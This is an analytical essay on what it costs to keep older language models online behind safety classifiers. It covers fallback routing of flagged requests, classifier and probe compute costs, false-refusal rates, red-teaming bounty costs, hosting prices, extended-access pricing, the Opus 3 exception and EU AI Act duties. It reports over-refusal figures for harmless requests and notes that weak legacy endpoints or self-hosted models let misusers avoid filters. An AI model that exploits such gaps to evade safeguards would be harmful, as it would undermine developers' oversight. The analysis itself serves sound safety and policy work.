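Anthropic initially planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. When it dropped the plan, it apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff", according to the statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

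Fallback gives a developer a new reason to keep an older model running, but it also makes that model's safeguards more important. Requests that reach Opus 4.8 this way are more likely to be harmful than ordinary traffic, because a classifier has already flagged them. Anthropic relies on Opus 4.8 being less capable and on its separate safety systems, which may block a request again.

The two arrangements could also conflict. If a developer sends flagged requests from a legacy endpoint to its newest model, and the newest model's filters send them back to an older one, a dangerous request could end up with the model the developer was trying to protect, or move back and forth between the two. The developer would do better to choose a model that refuses more reliably than the legacy model but would be less useful to an attacker than the newest.

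## What it costs to keep a guarded model online

A developer that keeps an old model online instead of retiring it must pay to host the model, run the classifiers, and have staff calibrate and test them on that model. The classifiers will also refuse some harmless requests. As customers leave, classifier computing and false refusals decrease, but hosting and testing expenses hardly fall, so each remaining request costs more.

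### Computing power for the classifiers

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues estimated that their pair of chemical weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They applied an estimated cost per token to a random sample of Claude.ai requests, assuming efficient software that avoids processing the same text twice. They also tried three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, which needs no training, but all three cost more to run than the trained pair.

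*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the running costs of four systems, with the cost of the oldest set at 100.

| Filters | Relative cost of the classifiers | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production design with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

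These are percentages of the cost of an earlier classifier system, not of the model's cost. If the oldest system added 23.7% to its model's cost, as the 2025 pair did, the production design, at 3.5% of that, would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers and the models they guarded differed.

An old endpoint could get most of the saving between the second and third rows, since both systems read only text. The newer large classifier and more efficient software together account for a threefold reduction. Most of the remaining saving comes from putting a smaller classifier in front of the large one.

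The further drop from 27.8 to 3.5 depends on the probe, which the developer would have to train anew for an old model. In the cascade, the small classifier accounts for about 77% of the cost, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units, and the large one for the other 6.4. The probe replaces the small classifier at almost no cost. It also passes on about 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, so the large classifier's cost falls to

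$$6.4 \times \frac{5.5}{10} \approx 3.5$$

This matches the reported figure, so the probe seems to explain the whole step. An old model without a probe would stay at 27.8, about eight times the cost of the production design.

Running a probe takes very little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. For an old model, the main expense is paying staff to train the probe and connect it to the software that runs the model.

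### The same filter on a cheaper model

A text classifier does roughly the same work whichever model wrote the text. If it adds a share $h$ to the cost of a model that costs $C$ per request, then on a model that costs $C'$ it adds

$$h' = h \times \frac{C}{C'}$$

For a model a quarter as expensive as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2025 classifiers would add $23.7\% \times 4$, or about 95%, to the cost. The next table applies the same calculation to all four systems, again assuming that the oldest one adds 23.7% to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

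| Filters | Added to the original model's cost | Added to the cost of a model a quarter as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 24% | 95% |
| Exchange classifier | 36% | 142% |
| Cascade | 6.6% | 26% |
| Production design with a probe | 0.8% | 3.3% |

A developer would therefore pay a 26% surcharge to guard a cheap old model with the cascade, but less than 1% to guard its newer, more expensive model with a probe. Building a probe for the old model would save about 23% of that model's running costs. If the work cost $50,000, an invented figure, it would pay for itself within a year on a model that costs more than about $217,000 a year to run. On a small endpoint, the cascade would cost less.

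Old models are not always cheap, and prices vary widely even among models of the same generation. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock. On the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, GPT-5.6 Sol costs 25 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna. If the prices reflect running costs, a text classifier that added 1% to the cost of running Sol would add 25% to the cost of running Luna.

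The same list includes gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's classifier that reads a written policy, so it's possible to estimate what a simple retrofit would cost at market prices. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 tokens and gets 500 back. The classifier reads all of this along with a 500-token policy, then writes 200 tokens of reasoning. (The token counts are invented.)

| Guarded model | Price of the exchange | Added by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Added by gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
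|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.05 cents | 1.7% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.088 cents | 20% | 48% |

The price for Claude Sonnet 5 is AWS's standard rate from September 2026, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The example covers one check, made after the model finishes its answer. Checking the answer as it streams would cost more, though a cheap topic filter in front of the classifier could make most of the checks unnecessary.

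### Harmless requests that fail

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while the production design of 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The first figure comes from a sample of conversations and the second from individual queries. If a conversation has eight exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is

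$$1 - 0.9995^8 \approx 0.4\%$$

The last generation of filters refused 0.073% of production traffic in the 2026 comparison. Measured that way, refusals fell by about a third.

The production design was the cheapest system, but it would refuse 500 requests in a million, compared with 360 for the cascade. The two systems guarded different models, so the production design's probe may not be the cause of the difference. But in a separate test, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their text classifiers did. An old endpoint without a probe might cost more to guard but refuse fewer harmless requests from biology customers.

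The refusals cost the developer little. If it sends 500 flagged requests a day to a newer model at a cent each, it spends $5 a day. Its customers may spend much more. Suppose one refusal in a hundred leads an app's owner to investigate, which takes a programmer half an hour at $100 an hour. Five investigations a day would cost customers $250, or about $91,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer that looks only at its own bill could set its thresholds too low.

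Sharma and colleagues report that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so an old endpoint with many chemistry customers would see a larger increase in refusals.

### Testing that the developer repeats for each model

The developer writes the classifier's rules, generates the examples and trains the text classifier once for all its models. It has to calibrate thresholds, do a shadow run and hire people to attack the system for each model. It should repeat some of this after each update to the shared classifier.

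Anthropic's bug bounty gives a rough idea of what testing costs. Sharma and colleagues report that the company paid participants $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. At that rate, the 1,736 hours that testers spent on the production design would cost about $35,000. Neither figure includes staff time. Because the bounty paid by results, an old model that is easier to break could cost more to test.

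Suppose calibration, retesting and red-teaming cost $100,000 a year for one old model. This cost stays the same as traffic falls.

| Requests per day | Testing cost per request |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.27 cents |
| 10,000 | 2.7 cents |
| 1,000 | 27 cents |

At the price of the Claude Sonnet 5 exchange above, a request earns 1.05 cents. Testing costs less than 3% of revenue if the model gets a million requests a day, but more than twice the revenue if it gets 10,000, not counting the cost of computing.

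Cutting an old model's testing budget in proportion to its traffic would be a mistake, because an attacker needs only one weak endpoint, however few other people use it. A developer could save money more safely by reusing attacks that testers have already found on its newer models, or by keeping fewer old models. If it has five old models, keeping only the most popular one would save $400,000 a year in this example.

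### The dispute over hosting

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites cost as a reason to retire models, and describes it as growing roughly linearly with the number of models served. If Anthropic is right, a company with ten models online pays about ten times as much as it would for one, though the least popular models may bring in very little.

Opponents of model retirement argue that a developer can run an old model on fewer machines as demand falls. They say most of the remaining cost would be software upkeep, which a rich company could afford. They add that the developer needn't host the model itself, because cloud companies already run copies of many models and a foundation could host those that nobody wants to serve commercially.

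Computing costs fall with demand, but only to a minimum. To answer quickly, a large model has to stay loaded on several expensive chips, even if nobody sends a request for an hour. AWS rents machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips, a plausible size for serving one copy of a large model. In January 2026, it raised the reserved price from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to ZDNet Korea's *AWS, AI GPU 일부 요금 15% 인상…기업 비용 부담 우려* (2026). TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026) gives a new rate of $5.97 per chip from July 1, or $47.76 for the machine, which is 38% more than before the January increase.

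At the July price, one machine running all year costs about $418,000, or $1,146 a day. If each request earns 1.05 cents, the old model needs about 109,000 requests a day to cover the machine. With 10,000 requests, it would earn $105 a day. These prices are for short-term reservations, and a large developer probably pays much less. The developer might also need a second machine in case the first fails.

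Rising chip prices also matter because, when chips are scarce, an idle machine costs the developer whatever it could have earned by using that machine for a newer model. The developer could free the machine by loading the old model only when somebody asks for it, but customers might then wait minutes for an answer. That delay could be acceptable to a researcher but not for a homework app.

The argument about software upkeep partly supports Anthropic's position. When engineers change their serving software to fix a security flaw or use a new type of chip, they have to make sure every old model still works. This takes about as long for a model with a hundred users as for one with a million, so the total work grows with the number of models. Both sides could therefore accept that costs are linear and still disagree about the cost per model, which Anthropic has not published.

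There is better evidence that other companies can host old models. Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own API on October 28, 2025. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives November 13, 2026 as their shutdown date in the Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore regions, more than a year later. But AWS already had the machines, software and customers, which a new foundation would lack at the start.

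Outside hosting is also harder when the old model needs guarding, because the host would have to keep the shared filters up to date and report flags to the developer. The host would need its own copy of the weights too, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

### Charging more for old models

A provider can cover the cost of an underused endpoint by raising its price. Bedrock does this through a stage called *public extended access*, for models launched there before September 7, 2026. AWS first labels a model "Legacy", which closes it to new customers. After at least three months, the model moves into extended access for at least three more. The model's developer sets prices during this stage, and AWS tells customers to expect them to be higher.

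In AWS's August 2026 price list, extended access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. That is twice the standard price of Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model. At double the price, the machine in the hosting example would break even at about 55,000 requests a day instead of 109,000.

Extended access can keep a model available well after its developer's shutdown date. TecAdmin lists November 30, 2026 as Anthropic's tentative retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Bedrock, the same model is due to enter extended access on January 8, 2027 and shut down on April 8.

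A higher price encourages customers who don't need the old model to leave, but does almost nothing to discourage misuse. At the extended-access price, 50 answers of the length in the earlier example would cost a misuser about one dollar. Closing the model to new customers probably helps more. AWS may also cut off customers who haven't used the model for 15 days, which could disable some forgotten keys before anyone steals them.

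Extended access may be ending. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on or after September 7, 2026, describes no such stage. Customers will get six months' notice before most new models are shut down, but only 45 days for some. After that, they can keep using a model only by arranging it privately with the model's developer.

### The exception for Claude Opus 3

A developer can also keep a retired model partly available, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and on the API by request. It says it intends to grant API access liberally and encourages anyone who would find the model valuable to apply.

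Anthropic chose Opus 3, a model from March 2024, because many users loved it and researchers found it interesting. Another reason was Anthropic's uncertainty about whether AI models have interests that matter morally. Staff interviewed the model about its preferences before retiring it, and later gave it a newsletter for its essays. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes the line between philosophical caution and marketing as increasingly blurred.

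The application step is the most useful part for a retrofit. It lets Anthropic learn who wants the model and why before they can build software on it, and it probably keeps traffic low enough for a few machines to handle. But anyone with a paid subscription can still use Opus 3 in the chat product without being vetted. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement which classifiers guard the model or what it costs to run.

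Anthropic described keeping Opus 3 available as an early, experimental step and made no commitment to do the same for every model. Two months earlier, it had said it might keep selected models available as the cost and complexity of doing so fell. If the cost per model is as high as the company suggests, it could afford to make an exception for one popular model but not for twenty.

### European duties for models already on the market

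Keeping a model available in the European Union can also create legal work. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. These duties include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2, 2025.

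The Act gives developers further duties if a model poses *systemic risk*, which it presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For an old model, much of this work would overlap with the calibration and red-teaming that a careful retrofit needs.

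The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines make compliance easier for older models. They don't require a developer to retrain a model or make it unlearn something where that is impossible for work already done. They make a similar allowance where information about the training data is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but the developer must disclose and justify the gap. A developer could therefore leave an old snapshot's weights unchanged and still have a way to comply.

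External safeguards fit the EU's approach to systemic risk fairly well. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with EU rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including after release. The chapter lists input and output filters as possible measures, along with training the model to refuse. The code doesn't establish that filters alone would be enough for a model with weak refusals, so a developer would still need results from testing the model and filters together.

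The deadline gives developers a modest reason to retire old models early, since a model that leaves the EU market before August 2027 presumably avoids most of the compliance work. Many will be gone by then for other reasons. For example, o3 leaves OpenAI's API in December 2026, according to dates collected by TecAdmin. The deadline would matter more for Claude Opus 3 if Anthropic still offers it in Europe in summer 2027.

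### What customers and researchers lose when a model retires

Retiring a model saves the developer money partly by shifting work to its customers. They have to test the replacement and find every place where their software names the old model. TecAdmin warns that searching the code won't find names stored in separate settings files or password managers. The first downside of retirement listed on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page is that users who value a specific model have to migrate.

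A rough calculation shows when keeping a model online longer would be worthwhile overall. Suppose each business customer spends $4,000 on a migration (40 hours at $100 an hour). If the developer releases one model a year and keeps each online for two years instead of one, customers can migrate every other year, which saves each of them an average of $2,000 a year. The developer has to keep one extra model online, which costs $518,000 a year at the earlier figures of $418,000 for a machine and $100,000 for testing. This would be worthwhile with more than about 260 such customers. The number of customers and their migration costs are guesses, and a developer would also have to count any extra misuse.

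A developer may retire a model even when the total benefit of keeping it is larger than the cost, because the benefit goes to the developer's customers. Extended-access pricing addresses this by letting customers pay to delay a migration. In the example, 300 customers could each pay about $1,730 a year to cover the extra cost and still save money.

Retirement can also move some traffic out of reach of any developer's safeguards. TecAdmin suggests that customers who want to avoid forced migrations run an open model on their own server, since nobody can retire it. This may be sensible for an ordinary business, but if the business runs an app that anyone can use, its users would no longer have to get past the developer's classifiers, and no one outside the business could ban them.

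When a model is retired, researchers who study how models change over time can't migrate to a newer one, because they need the old model itself. Anthropic acknowledges that there is still a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones. Preserving the weights doesn't help outside researchers, who can't run experiments on a model in storage.

Retiring an old model would restrict who can run some experiments, including the still-missing test of an old model and a new one behind the same current filters. While the old model is online, independent researchers can attack it and publish the results. After retirement, only the developer can run that test, unless the developer grants access on request, as Anthropic does for Opus 3.
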